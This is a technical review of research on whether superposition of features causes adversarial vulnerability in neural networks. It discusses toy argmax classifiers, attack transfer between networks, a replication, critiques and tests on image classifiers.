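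Stevinson and colleagues compare their hypothesis with the alternative that adversarial perturbations are random with respect to the geometry of the features. Alignment near 1 rules out this alternative, but it was already unlikely for a gradient attack on a linear network, however its features are arranged. High alignment here mainly confirms that PGD optimises well, and a shortfall from 1 measures how much PGD mixed the directions of several targets or how early it stopped.

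The replication provides direct evidence for this objection. Besides the untargeted attacks, it included a targeted attack on every ordered pair of classes, and the alignment was above 0.96 for successful and failed attacks alike. The alignment persisted in networks with as many dimensions as classes (k = m), where every class can have its own direction. In those networks, the perturbations matched the formula closely but the attacks failed. Because the alignment appears both with and without superposition, it cannot establish superposition as the cause.

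The formula also explains the failure. Suppose only the source class is present in the input, with value a. If the directions are evenly spread, the attack changes the network's answer once its budget reaches

a √((1 − o) m / 2k).

When the network's answer changes, the perturbation has closed only a fraction (1 − o) m/k of the true gap between source and target. With three classes per dimension and a pair at right angles, the fraction is one third, so the input still has clearly more evidence for the source when the network switches to the target. With one class per dimension and all directions at right angles, the fraction is 1, so the network's answer and the correct answer change at the same moment. No adversarial example is possible in that case, even though the perturbation is perfectly aligned.

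Linearity does not guarantee every part of the corollary. Proposition 1 holds for any encoder and decoder, but interpreting the entries of g as overlaps between classes relies on the finding that each class has about the same direction in the encoder and the decoder. A stricter test would predict the perturbation from the decoder alone, by replacing each encoder direction v_i with the decoder row of its class. A match in a deep image classifier would be stronger evidence, because many nonlinear layers separate the input from the class directions.

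### Pushes on unrelated classes and differences between pairs

Two predictions do depend on superposition. The first is that when features overlap, the best perturbation changes evidence for classes unrelated to the source or target, as well as the source and target inputs, which are all it changes without overlap. Stevinson and colleagues show this in a network with seven classes in two dimensions, where PGD perturbed a class 2 input so that the network assigned it to class 6. The attack raised evidence for classes whose directions pointed along the resulting shift in the hidden layer and lowered evidence for those that pointed against it, roughly in proportion. They also trained a network with one class held at right angles to the others, and attacks between the other classes did not change its input.

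The share of the margin's rise that comes from unrelated classes would summarize this effect better than the cosine similarity, because it changes with the amount of superposition and the cosine similarity does not. For evenly spread directions, this share should be 1 − (1 − o) m/k. For a pair at right angles, that is zero with one class per dimension and two thirds with three classes per dimension.

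The other prediction is that some pairs of classes should be easier to attack than others. When the source and target classes overlap more, a smaller perturbation is enough to change the answer, because their readouts start closer together and unrelated classes contribute more of the change. The replication found this pattern in networks with superposition, where targeted attacks succeeded more often between classes whose decoder directions interfered more.

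A rough calculation indicates how large the differences could be. It assumes that there are three classes per dimension, that the directions are evenly spread, and that only the source class is present, with a random value between 0 and 1. It also assumes that no third class overtakes the source or the target.

| Overlap between source and target | Budget needed when the source value is 1 | True gap closed when the answer changes | Success at a budget of 0.2, stopping at once | Success at a budget of 0.2, using all of it |
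|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 17% | 69% | 58% |
| 0 | 0.41 | 33% | 49% | 33% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 40% | 20% |

The last two columns differ because an attack that continues after the network's answer has changed may also change the correct answer, in which case it no longer counts as a success. Running PGD to the end can therefore raise the alignment while lowering the success rate. The success rate drops less for pairs with a high overlap, because attacks on them alter the true evidence less.

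In a photograph classifier, resemblance between classes could explain a link between overlap and attack success. Cats and dogs look alike, so a network might both store them along similar directions and confuse them easily. In the basic argmax task, classes don't resemble each other because the experimenters draw the evidence for each one independently. Two classes overlap only because the network has too few dimensions to keep them apart.

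## Correlated features, shared geometry and attacks that transfer

An attack transfers when a perturbation made for one network also fools another. Attackers who cannot see a network's weights can therefore train a substitute, attack it, and use the same perturbation on the target. If attacks exploit overlaps between features, they should transfer between networks with the same overlaps. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that this could happen if correlations in the data strongly influence how networks arrange their features. Gorton and Lewis argue more specifically that networks are more likely to superpose features that rarely occur together, so networks trained on similar data should superpose the same ones.

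### Rotating a network leaves its attacks unchanged

Two networks can have different weights but identical overlaps. Let Q be any rotation or reflection of the hidden layer, so that Q^T Q = I. Take an argmax classifier with encoder W_e and class directions w_c, and build a second one with encoder QW_e and class directions Qw_c. The best L2 attack from class s to class t on the first network is parallel to g = W_e^T (w_t − w_s). On the second network it is parallel to

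g' = (QW_e)^T (Qw_t − Qw_s) = W_e^T Q^T Q (w_t − w_s) = g.

The best attack is therefore the same for both. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) prove this as Proposition 2 of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They assume that the decoder is the transpose of the encoder, but the proof works for any decoder that rotates along with its encoder.

The two networks share every attack because their readouts are the same for every input: W_d Q^T Q W_e x = W_d W_e x. The same holds for the tied autoencoder, where rotating W leaves W^T W unchanged. The training loss doesn't depend on orientation, so networks that start from different random weights can end up as rotated copies of each other.

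This only helps an attacker who changes the input. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect of changing the hidden layer directly and then applying the same change to a randomly rotated copy. The effect on the copy is as likely to hinder the attacker as to help, and its average size is about 26 per cent of the original effect with 10 hidden dimensions and 3.5 per cent with 512. They also trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers, differing only in random seed, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Perturbations of the input worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used to make them. Most changes to hidden layers did not transfer, although some at the first layer did.

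### The same shape with the classes in different places

Two networks can also arrange their directions in the same shape but assign the classes to them differently. Take the hexagon from the earlier attack on class 1, with class 2 as the target and a budget of 0.2. Network B has the same hexagon, except that classes 3 and 6 have swapped places:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Class 6 | Change in margin |
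|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation made for network A | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.12 | |
| Effect per unit in network A | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.35 |
| Effect per unit in network B | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.12 |

In network B, the perturbation makes class 1 more secure. The source and target are in the same positions as in network A, but the two unrelated classes that accounted for most of the perturbation's effect there now have the opposite effect.

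For two networks with different overlaps, the cosine between g and g' gives the attack's efficiency on the second network, which is its effect as a fraction of the best attack's effect there. In large networks with unrelated arrangements, the contributions of the other classes roughly cancel, and only the source and target entries agree. The efficiency then roughly equals those two entries' share of the original effect, such as the one third calculated earlier for three classes per dimension. Some attacks should therefore transfer even without a shared arrangement, especially on inputs close to a boundary or with a large budget. Stevinson and colleagues' results for six classes in two dimensions fit this: with independent data, about 10 per cent of attacks transferred at budgets of 0.05 and 0.1, and 31 per cent at 0.5.

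### Three kinds of training data

To vary how similar the arrangements are, Stevinson and colleagues trained argmax classifiers on three kinds of data:

- Independent: each input is active or inactive regardless of the others.
- Paired: each input of one class has a partner in another class, and the two are always active together.
- Cyclic: the classes form a ring. Each example draws a random position on the ring, which sets the probability that each class is active. Neighbouring classes therefore often occur together, and distant ones rarely do.

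They then compared networks that differed only in their random seed. They calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of input directions in each network, and measured the geometric similarity of two networks as the correlation between their sets of cosines. Rotated copies score 1, while the two hexagons above score only 0.26 if each class has one input.

The version of the study for ICML 2026 uses 45 pairs of seeds. It reports these means and standard deviations:

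| Training data | Similarity, k = 6, m = 2 | Similarity, k = 30, m = 10 | Similarity, k = 90, m = 30 | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 ± 0.15 | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.17 ± 0.01 | 5 ± 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 ± 0.07 | 0.26 ± 0.07 | 0.25 ± 0.01 | 33 ± 18% |
| Cyclic | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 98 ± 11% |

Stevinson and colleagues do not state the number of classes for these transfer rates. The 2025 version used 25 pairs of networks with seven classes in two dimensions. Its rates were 18 ± 9, 32 ± 20 and 94 ± 12 per cent. The order is the same, but the rate for independent data is more than three times as high.

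The similarity of 0.17 for independent data probably overstates how much those networks have in common. The measure includes pairs of inputs from the same class, which point in nearly the same direction as each other in every network. In the larger networks, these pairs alone would produce a similarity of about 0.2 with two inputs per class and 0.25 with three, even if the networks arranged the classes in unrelated ways. The arrangements should be unrelated, because independent classes are interchangeable. Six classes can go around a hexagon in 60 orders, not counting rotations and reflections, and nothing in training favors any of them.

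Pairing removes some of this freedom, but less in large networks. It constrains one of each class's five overlaps when there are six classes, but only one of 89 when there are ninety, which may be why the similarity falls from 0.47 to 0.25. In the cyclic pattern, every pair of classes co-occurs at its own rate, so swapping two classes generally changes the loss.

With four classes in two dimensions and a budget of 0.1, 98.5 per cent of attacks transferred between networks trained on the most strongly correlated data, compared with 10 per cent between networks trained on independent data. General weakness cannot account for this gap. Networks trained on strongly correlated data are often easier to fool, so more attacks of any origin might succeed against them, but in this setting both groups classified nearly the same share of attacked inputs correctly (88.7 per cent for correlated data and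 88.1 per cent for independent data).

The significance tests are less convincing than the gap itself, because the 45 pairs of networks are not independent measurements. They come from only ten networks, each of which appears in nine pairs. A useful further test would keep the data the same by staying within the paired regime, where transfer varies widely, and check whether the pairs of networks with the most similar geometry also share the most attacks.

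The Second Look replication also found that similarity and transfer both rose from independent to paired to cyclic data, including in networks with more inputs. Independent data again produced unrelated arrangements. The values for paired and cyclic data differed from the original ones, which the replicators attribute to different parameter choices. They measured the transfer of targeted attacks, which could also affect the comparison if the original study counted any wrong answer as a success.

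### Do classes that occur together become orthogonal or merge?

In the original study, Stevinson and colleagues explain the shared arrangements by "interference avoidance", in which classes that often occur together move to positions where they interfere as little as possible, ideally at right angles. The replicators disagree, having found that such classes tilted towards each other.

The replicators varied the probability that a class is active when its partner is, at several hidden-layer widths. In narrow hidden layers, the partners' directions moved closer together as this probability rose, until the pairs had merged into roughly three directions. In wider layers, the partners' directions stayed nearly orthogonal or separate at every probability.

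Both outcomes fit the order of preference that Elhage and colleagues found in the tied autoencoder. In two dimensions, the partners in each correlated pair were at right angles when there were two pairs and side by side when there were three. In a larger network with two groups of ten correlated features and ten dimensions, the features within each group were nearly orthogonal and overlapped with features in the other group.

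As the data became less sparse, pairs began to merge into single directions that stored only the sum of the two features. None of three pairs merged at feature densities below about 0.05, and all three had merged by about 0.25. Merging saves space and loses only a modest amount of information. If two features are always active together, with independent values between 0 and 1, their sum accounts for seven eighths of their combined squared size, compared with half for a dimension that stores only one of them.

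In a classifier, two classes that point in exactly the same direction always have equal readouts, so on an input that contains only those two, the readouts don't show which has more evidence. Placing partner classes too far apart also causes errors, because an absent class that lies between them can get the highest readout, as class 3 did in model A.

Partners can still be at right angles when dimensions are scarce. For example, three pairs fit into two dimensions at 0 and 90 degrees, 120 and 210 degrees, and 240 and 330 degrees, with no other class between partners. Whether a network finds this arrangement or merges its pairs must therefore also depend on other conditions, such as the sparsity of the data or the length of training. The replicators trained for 20,000 steps in their robustness tests, compared with 5,000 in the original study, and Elhage and colleagues saw one case of merging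 that was a failure of optimisation. Running both programs with the same settings would show which condition matters.

Wilkinson and Anley followed the change in a simpler case, a tied autoencoder with three features in two dimensions. One feature was independent, and they raised the correlation between the other two from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At zero correlation, these two formed an antipodal pair, with the third feature at right angles to both. Antipodal features cancel when they occur together, so as the correlation rose, the two became neighbours, as close to right angles as the third feature allowed. Near full correlation, the network kept the third feature orthogonal to the average of the pair. Wilkinson and Anley interpret this as a shift towards prioritising detecting whether the pair is present over telling its members apart.

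In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, the arrangement of 12 cyclically correlated features depended on the number of hidden dimensions. A ReLU autoencoder placed the features in a circle that followed their correlations when it had fewer than six hidden dimensions, and in antipodal pairs when it had six to ten. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours arrangements in which correlated features reinforce each other, because these need smaller weights.

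Whether correlated features are orthogonal or merged does not affect transfer, as long as both networks arrange them in the same way. Width matters more, because two networks trained on the same data might have different overlaps if one is wider. An attack that relies on one network's overlaps could then fail on the other.

### Transfer between larger networks

Shared overlaps are enough to make attacks transfer between these classifiers, but transfer does not require superposition, because the proof of Proposition 2 also applies to a network whose features are all at right angles. In a linear classifier whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder, the overlaps determine every readout, so two such networks with the same overlaps compute the same function. The experiment therefore cannot show whether attacks transfer because the networks share a geometry or because they behave identically.

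Gupta and colleagues give an example in which attacks transfer between networks even when the angles between their encoder directions differ. They transform the hidden layer by any invertible matrix and adjust the readout to compensate. This can change the angles, but the network's function and the effect of every input perturbation stay the same. For attacks to transfer, the networks must share the combined effect of encoder and decoder, not similar encoder angles.

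The evidence from larger networks is mixed. *Signal in the Noise* supports a role for interference. It identifies pairs of unrelated features that interfere in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. Interventions based on the patterns shared by both models also changed the predictions of other models. These interventions included changes to prompts and individual neurons, so they are not directly comparable to small perturbations of an image.

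*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes the transfer of attacks between image classifiers to sensitivity to the same regions of the input. Adversarially trained classifiers were sensitive to similar regions even when their architectures differed, and ordinary PGD attacks transferred between them about as well as attacks designed to transfer. Whenever at least one of the two networks had ordinary training, the similarity between their sensitive regions was close to zero and attacks transferred weakly. In Gorton and Lewis's toy models, adversarial training reduced superposition. If it does the same in image classifiers, attacks transfer best between the networks with the least superposition. Interference could still explain this if adversarial training also makes the remaining overlaps between features more alike across networks, which researchers could test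 by comparing the overlaps before and after it.

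## Tests of whether superposition causes the vulnerability

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper questioned whether the results of Elhage and colleagues show that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability. Vulnerability rose with features per dimension in their experiment, but a third factor could raise both. Casper suggested that this factor could be the number of features the network has to learn. A network that has to learn more features represents them more densely, and it may also be easier to attack because the attacker has more features to use.

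Elhage and colleagues intervened on sparsity, which also changes the inputs and the attack budget. Their experiments also can't distinguish between the two parts of Casper's suggestion, the number of features and their density. At a fixed width, a network that stores more features also stores them more densely. Separating the two effects requires networks that store similar numbers of features in layers of different widths.

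Casper also objected that the measure depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling a layer's weights quadruples its features per dimension but doesn't change which class the network picks. One reply, which Casper accepted, was that the tied autoencoder can't be rescaled so freely. It uses W twice and has to reproduce its input, so with columns of length 1 and no bias, doubling W would turn an output of 0.6 into 2.4 and sharply increase the loss. Training therefore fixes the scale, though not at exactly 1 (the pentagon's columns have length 1.17). The dimensionality of a single feature, D_i, doesn't depend on scale, and it broadly agrees with the coarser measure.

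Software usually scales a layer's initial weights according to its width, which could distort comparisons between networks of different widths. This scaling cannot explain the results of Gorton and Lewis, because their 30 networks all have the same width.

The objection Casper considered most important concerns larger networks. If superposition causes the vulnerability and narrow layers force more superposition, deep, narrow networks should be easier to attack than shallow, wide ones with the same performance and number of parameters. But *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compared image classifiers with 343 combinations of depth and 512 combinations of width, all adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, and found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones for the same amount of computation.

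A critic of this argument saw no reason to expect more superposition in the deep, narrow networks if both kinds learn the same features with the same number of neurons. Casper answered that, of two layers carrying the same amount of information about an input, the narrower must carry more per neuron. That is true of a single layer, but a deep network can spread its features over many layers. The comparison also does not measure superposition, and it matches networks by computation, not by performance or parameters. Across all the networks, neither depth nor width correlated substantially with robustness. The result is therefore weak evidence against superposition as a cause. The argmax classifier allows more direct tests because an experimenter can change its width or its number of classes while keeping everything else fixed.

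### Removing the compression

Stevinson and colleagues trained argmax classifiers with as many dimensions as classes (k = m), so that every class could have its own direction. None of their 1,000 attacks on these classifiers succeeded at any budget they tried.

An attack counts as a success only if it leaves the correct answer unchanged, which nearly guarantees this result. When the class directions are at right angles and equally long, the network's answer and the correct answer always change together. The experiment therefore tests whether training produces this arrangement and provides little evidence about attackers.

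Training seems to come close to a perfect arrangement but not reach it. Stevinson and colleagues also report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly after an attack. With a budget of 0.2, it was 98.7 per cent for two classes in two dimensions and 92.0 per cent for five classes in five dimensions, compared with the 100 per cent that a perfect arrangement would score.

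Mistakes on clean inputs lower robust accuracy, but the trained networks get more than 95 per cent of clean inputs right, so these mistakes should explain at most five of the eight missing points for five classes. Attacks that change the correct answer are unlikely to explain the shortfall. A budget of 0.2 can close a gap of 0.28 between two classes, enough to change the correct answer on about 28 per cent of inputs with one active feature. If those inputs counted as errors, both scores would be far lower. Most likely, training stopped before the directions were exactly orthogonal and equally long.

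Even a tiny imperfection in a network creates adversarial examples, although PGD can miss them. Suppose a network overweights class 2 by 2 per cent, and an input has 0.20 of evidence for class 1 and none for class 2. As an attacker moves evidence from class 1 to class 2, the network's answer changes at 0.099 and the correct answer changes at 0.100. An attacker who stops between these points has an adversarial example. But PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget moves 0.035 at a time, so it goes from 0.071 to 0.106 and both answers change in the same step.

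Such an adversarial example hardly matters, because the two classes are almost tied when the network errs. Counting successes is less informative than measuring how much of its lead the source class still has when the network changes its prediction. Here about 1 per cent of the original lead remains, compared with two thirds when there are three classes per dimension and a pair at right angles.

### A compressed classifier without adversarial examples

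Compression alone doesn't make an argmax classifier vulnerable. Place three classes in two dimensions at the corners of an equilateral triangle, so that each pair overlaps by −1/2. With one input per class, the readout for class c is

z_c = x_c − ½ (the sum of the other two inputs) = 1.5 x_c − 0.5 (x_1 + x_2 + x_3).

The last term is the same for all three classes, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The network always picks the class with the most evidence, even though it stores more features than it has dimensions and they all interfere with each other. The same is true for any k classes in k − 1 dimensions if every pair overlaps by −1/(k − 1).

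An attacker can use a third class only if it overlaps differently with the source and the target. In the triangle, all overlaps are equal, so the best attack moves evidence from the source to the target and leaves the third class's evidence unchanged. Equal overlaps among k unit vectors require at least k − 1 dimensions. With m + 2 or more classes in m dimensions, some class must therefore overlap unequally with two others, and adversarial examples become unavoidable.

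This suggests a control that the published experiments lack, which is to train networks with three classes in two dimensions, or six in five. These networks would have superposition by any of the usual definitions, but their robust accuracy should be close to 100 per cent if training finds the symmetrical arrangement. A marked drop in their accuracy would suggest a cause other than unequal interference. The prediction applies only to classifiers. A tied autoencoder has to reproduce the values of its features as well as rank them, so interference still causes errors when its features form a symmetrical triangle.

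### Adding classes at a fixed width

In a further control, Stevinson and colleagues kept the hidden layer at two or five dimensions and raised the number of classes. The Second Look replication repeated the experiment. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent at a budget of 0.2:

| Classes per dimension (k/m) | m = 2, original | m = 2, replication | m = 5, original | m = 5, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
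| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Robust accuracy falls steadily in all four columns, but the two studies' results differ by up to 19 points. The replicators attribute their higher figures at m = 2 to their longer training, and their lower figures at m = 5 to a stronger attack with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts. The original study describes these attack settings, but its released code omits them.

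The weaker attack can hide the effect. With the released code, robust accuracy at m = 5 was 95.0 per cent for five classes and 97.0 per cent for ten, so doubling the compression did not appear to reduce robustness. The published figure for ten classes is 87.2 per cent, so the released code does not exactly reproduce the published table.

The point at which the attack stops may also matter, and a rough calculation for two dimensions shows how much. The calculation assumes each class has one input, the directions are evenly spaced around a circle, and only the source class is active, with a random value a between 0 and 1. By the earlier formula, the network changes its answer once the budget reaches a √((1 − o) m / 2k), where o is the overlap between neighbouring classes. With a budget of 0.2, the answer changes whenever a is below 0.40 for four classes or 0.69 for six, and always changes for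 eight.

An attack that stops at that moment succeeds every time. An attack that goes on to use its whole budget also changes the correct answer when a is below about 0.2, and those cases don't count as successes. The predicted robust accuracies, in per cent, are:

| Classes in two dimensions | Predicted, stopping at once | Predicted, using the whole budget | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
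| 2 | 100 | 100 | 98.7 | 100 |
| 4 | 60 | 80 | 75.8 | 79.5 |
| 6 | 31 | 51 | 31.0 | 50.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 20 | 11.1 | 18.7 |

The replication ran PGD to the end, and its results are within about 1.3 points of the whole-budget prediction in every row, which is closer than expected from such a rough calculation. For four, six and eight classes, the original figures lie between the two predictions or on the edge of that range. This would make sense if the original attack stopped when the answer changed but sometimes overshot because its steps were coarse. Much of the difference between the studies at m = 2 could then come from the stopping rule rather than the length of training. Running both stopping rules on the same trained networks would settle whether it does.

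The calculation uses only the overlaps, the budget and the input distribution, with nothing fitted to the results. Its agreement with the replication is better evidence for interference than the downward trend is, because many explanations would predict that trend.

The table of both studies' results also helps to separate the two parts of Casper's suggestion, the number of features and their density. With eight classes in two dimensions, robust accuracy is 11.1 per cent in the original study and 18.7 per cent in the replication. With ten classes in five dimensions, it is 87.2 and 70.5 per cent. The attacker has more classes to use in the wider network but does much worse, so in this task, at least, robustness depends on how tightly the network packs its classes.

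Stevinson and colleagues designed the experiment to separate the effects of superposition from those of capacity. They conclude that a wider network is more robust at equal compression, but the first row of their results shows the opposite. In the replication, the wider network has a clear advantage only at four classes per dimension and does worse at one and two.

This network cannot separate low capacity from forced interference, because here they are the same restriction. Its readouts depend only on the product of the decoder and the encoder, W_d W_e, and the width of the hidden layer only limits the rank of that product. Additional dimensions can reduce interference, but they have no other use. Telling the two apart requires a network that also uses its dimensions for something else, which is one reason Stevinson and colleagues also tested image classifiers on blurred and noisy pictures.

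### Holding one class at right angles

The tests so far compare different networks. Stevinson and colleagues compared classes within a single network by holding one class at right angles to the others. Attacks between the other classes did not change the isolated class's inputs. The formula for the best attack requires this, so the result mostly confirms the geometry. But it also shows that changing a class's overlaps with other classes can switch its part in an attack on or off, without changing the data or the size of the network.

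Isolation does not make the class itself safe. Take seven classes in three dimensions, with six at the corners of a regular hexagon in a plane and the seventh at right angles to that plane. An attack from the seventh class to one in the hexagon can still use the other five, because they overlap with the target:

| Attack | Budget needed when the source value is 1 | True lead left when the answer changes |
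|---|---|---|
| Between neighbours in the hexagon | 0.29 | 83% |
| From the isolated class to the hexagon | 0.50 | 50% |
| Between two classes, if all seven were at right angles | 0.71 | 0% |

The isolated class is harder to attack than the other classes, but interference still accounts for half of the attack's effect. Isolating it also leaves each of the other six classes with only 1/3 of a dimension, compared with the 3/7 each would have if all seven were spread evenly.

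Measuring attack success against the isolated class would be a stronger test than checking which inputs change. If interference is the cause, the perturbation budget needed to attack that class should lie between the budgets needed with full superposition and with no superposition.

### One image, with and without compression

Wilkinson and Anley built a control in which a single network processes the same image with and without superposition. Their classifier of handwritten digits, trained on the MNIST data set, has a hidden layer of 128 units, each of which acts as a feature. A penalty on activity encourages the network to use as few of them as it needs. From this layer the network splits into two branches:

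- The standard branch passes the features directly to a final layer that names the digit.
- The compressed branch first squeezes the features into two dimensions, recovers them as in the tied autoencoder, and then uses the same final layer.

Training optimised the accuracy of both branches together. On ordinary test images, compression reduced accuracy only slightly, from 95.81 per cent in the standard branch to 94.34 per cent in the compressed branch. Nearly 40 of the 128 features ever became active, and the network packed these into the two dimensions in groups that largely correspond to digits.

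The features for 5 lie between those for 3 and those for 0. Wilkinson and Anley therefore predicted that an image containing both a 3 and a 0 would look like a 5 after compression. They first added the two images that most strongly activate one feature for 3 and one for 0. The compressed branch strongly classified the result as a 5. The standard branch gave no digit a high probability, but ranked 3 highest.

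They then drew an image combining a 3 and a 0 by hand, using only black and white pixels. It activated one feature for 0 and two for 3, and no others. After compression, four features for 5 became active, and the compressed branch again classified the image as a 5. The two images are about 21 degrees apart in the compressed plane, so the attack does not depend on one exact direction.

The error can be explained by a simple model in which the directions for 3 and 0 lie at an angle θ on either side of the direction for 5, all three have length 1, and both 3 and 0 are fully present. The readout for 5 is 2 cos θ. The readouts for 3 and 0 are each 1 + cos 2θ, which equals 2 cos² θ. When θ is between 0 and 90 degrees, cos θ is between 0 and 1, so the absent 5 has the highest readout. Ordinary training images rarely activate features for both digits at full strength, so this error adds little to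 the loss.

The design holds more constant than a comparison of separate networks does. Both branches use the same image, features and final layer, so the difference between their answers must come from the compression and recovery.

This experiment tests a different kind of attack, however. Adding a whole digit is a large, obvious change that strongly activates a few features, whereas an adversarial perturbation slightly changes many inputs. The combined image also has no clear correct label, although the confident answer of 5 is an error because a person would see no 5 in the picture. The compression is also extreme. With ten classes in two dimensions, a class will often lie between two others. In a wider layer, the attacker would usually need more features to imitate a target.

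The same network could also be used to test small perturbations, by running PGD on each branch with the same budget and comparing their robust accuracies. Any difference between the branches should shrink as the width of the compressed layer increases from two towards 128 with the features held fixed.

### What adversarial training adds

If superposition causes vulnerability, making a network robust might reduce its superposition. Adversarial training did lower the number of features per dimension in the toy models of Gorton and Lewis and of Elimadi. Elhage and colleagues had briefly tested this earlier and found the same, although they needed attacks of 80 per cent of the input's length to eliminate superposition entirely.

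This evidence shows how training for robustness affects superposition, which does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability. A network might drop features under attack for reasons unrelated to interference.

Elimadi's second experiment used 30 strong features, scaled up by a factor of 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled down to a fifth. At all four levels of sparsity tested, between 0.78 and 0.90, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, ordinary training dropped none. But the attack budget was a tenth of the average length of an input, or about 0.95 at a sparsity of 0.9, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. The budget was therefore several times what an attacker needed to erase or invent any weak feature. Dropping these features would help the network even if each had its own dimension, so the result doesn't show that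 the network dropped them because they overlapped.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features in use. They trained image classifiers of several designs with PGD and measured each layer's effective features. The measure takes each feature's share p_i of the total activity and computes

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of the four accounts for 70 per cent of the activity and the others for 10 per cent each, F is 2.6.

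On tasks with two classes, adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its starting value, but on tasks with ten classes it lowered F by up to 60 per cent. Networks with one hidden layer of 8 units lost effective features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them, even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add features as a defence, while those with too little capacity lose features.

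This contradicts the simple prediction that robustness always comes with fewer features. It is weaker evidence against the idea that interference causes vulnerability, because F does not measure overlap. F can rise because the network uses the same features more evenly, and a wide layer can add features without increasing their overlap. Bereska and colleagues themselves refer to superposition only when F exceeds the number of neurons. They also fitted their trends to clean and attacked inputs together, so part of a rise in F could reflect the attacks' effect on activity rather than what the network has learned. They leave the causal question open and propose settling it by restricting superposition through a network's design and then measuring robustness.

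### Sufficient, necessary or main cause

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The argmax task is a good test of sufficiency because it has few other sources of vulnerability. The correct answer is an exact sum, the data contain no misleading patterns, and a network with enough dimensions can solve the task perfectly. The triangle is an exception, but superposition is sufficient in this task once there are at least two more classes than dimensions.

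A network can be vulnerable without superposition. For example, it might represent two classes at right angles, so that they do not interfere, but have a badly learned weight that multiplies the evidence for class 2 by 1.2. If the evidence is 0.50 for class 1 and 0.38 for class 2, the readouts are 0.50 and 0.46, and the network correctly chooses class 1. Raising the evidence for class 2 by 0.05 lifts its readout to 0.52. The weight then causes the network to choose class 2, even though class 1 still has more evidence.

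Experiments on these toy models cannot establish whether superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples in general. Interference accounts for nearly all of the toy models' vulnerability because the experimenters left out almost every other weakness. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary explanation for adversarial examples, but acknowledge that they cannot measure how much of the vulnerability it causes. Stevinson and colleagues expect that amount to vary, since an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. Superposition might then be the main cause in networks with too few dimensions for their features and matter less elsewhere.

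Casper judged the evidence to favour a rival explanation, in which networks rely on real but fragile patterns in the data. A toy model with both superposition and such patterns could compare their effects directly. An experimenter could add a fragile pattern to the argmax task by giving each class an extra, faint input that almost always accompanies the correct class during training but does not count towards its sum. The experimenter could then measure how much of the attack's effect comes from these faint inputs and how much from unrelated classes, to see which weakness the attack exploits more at each width.

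## The same tests on image classifiers

A trained image classifier probably has both weaknesses already, but nobody can list all its features. Stevinson and colleagues therefore tested only its final step, which turns the last hidden layer into one readout per class. As in the argmax classifier, this step's weights give each class a known direction.

Their main network is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into small patches and processes them through 12 layers. They inserted a narrow linear layer just before the class readouts, so that k classes had to share m dimensions, and trained the whole network from scratch. The images came from CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They also used STL-10 (10 classes), but trained a ResNet-50 on it because it has too few labelled images to train a ViT. They trained five networks with different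 random seeds at each width.

### Two profiles of an attack

No pixel carries evidence for only one class, so a perturbation of an image can't be compared with Proposition 1 input by input. Stevinson and colleagues instead describe each successful attack by two lists with one number per class:

- The measured profile shows how the perturbation pushes each class in pixel space. Its entry for class c is g_c · δ, where g_c is the gradient of readout c with respect to the pixels. This is approximately the change in that readout.
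- The predicted profile comes from the class directions alone. Its entry for class c is w_c · (w_t − w_s), the overlap with the target minus the overlap with the source.

They then calculate the correlation between the two lists, leaving out the source and target classes. Any successful attack raises the target relative to the source, so including those classes would inflate the correlation. In one example, a perturbation that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the readout for horse and raised the one for ship, as the overlaps predicted.

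The attacks used PGD with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, which changes each colour value by at most two steps on a scale of 255. The average correlations were:

| Network and images | 5 classes per dimension | 3.3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| ViT, Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
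| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-100 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

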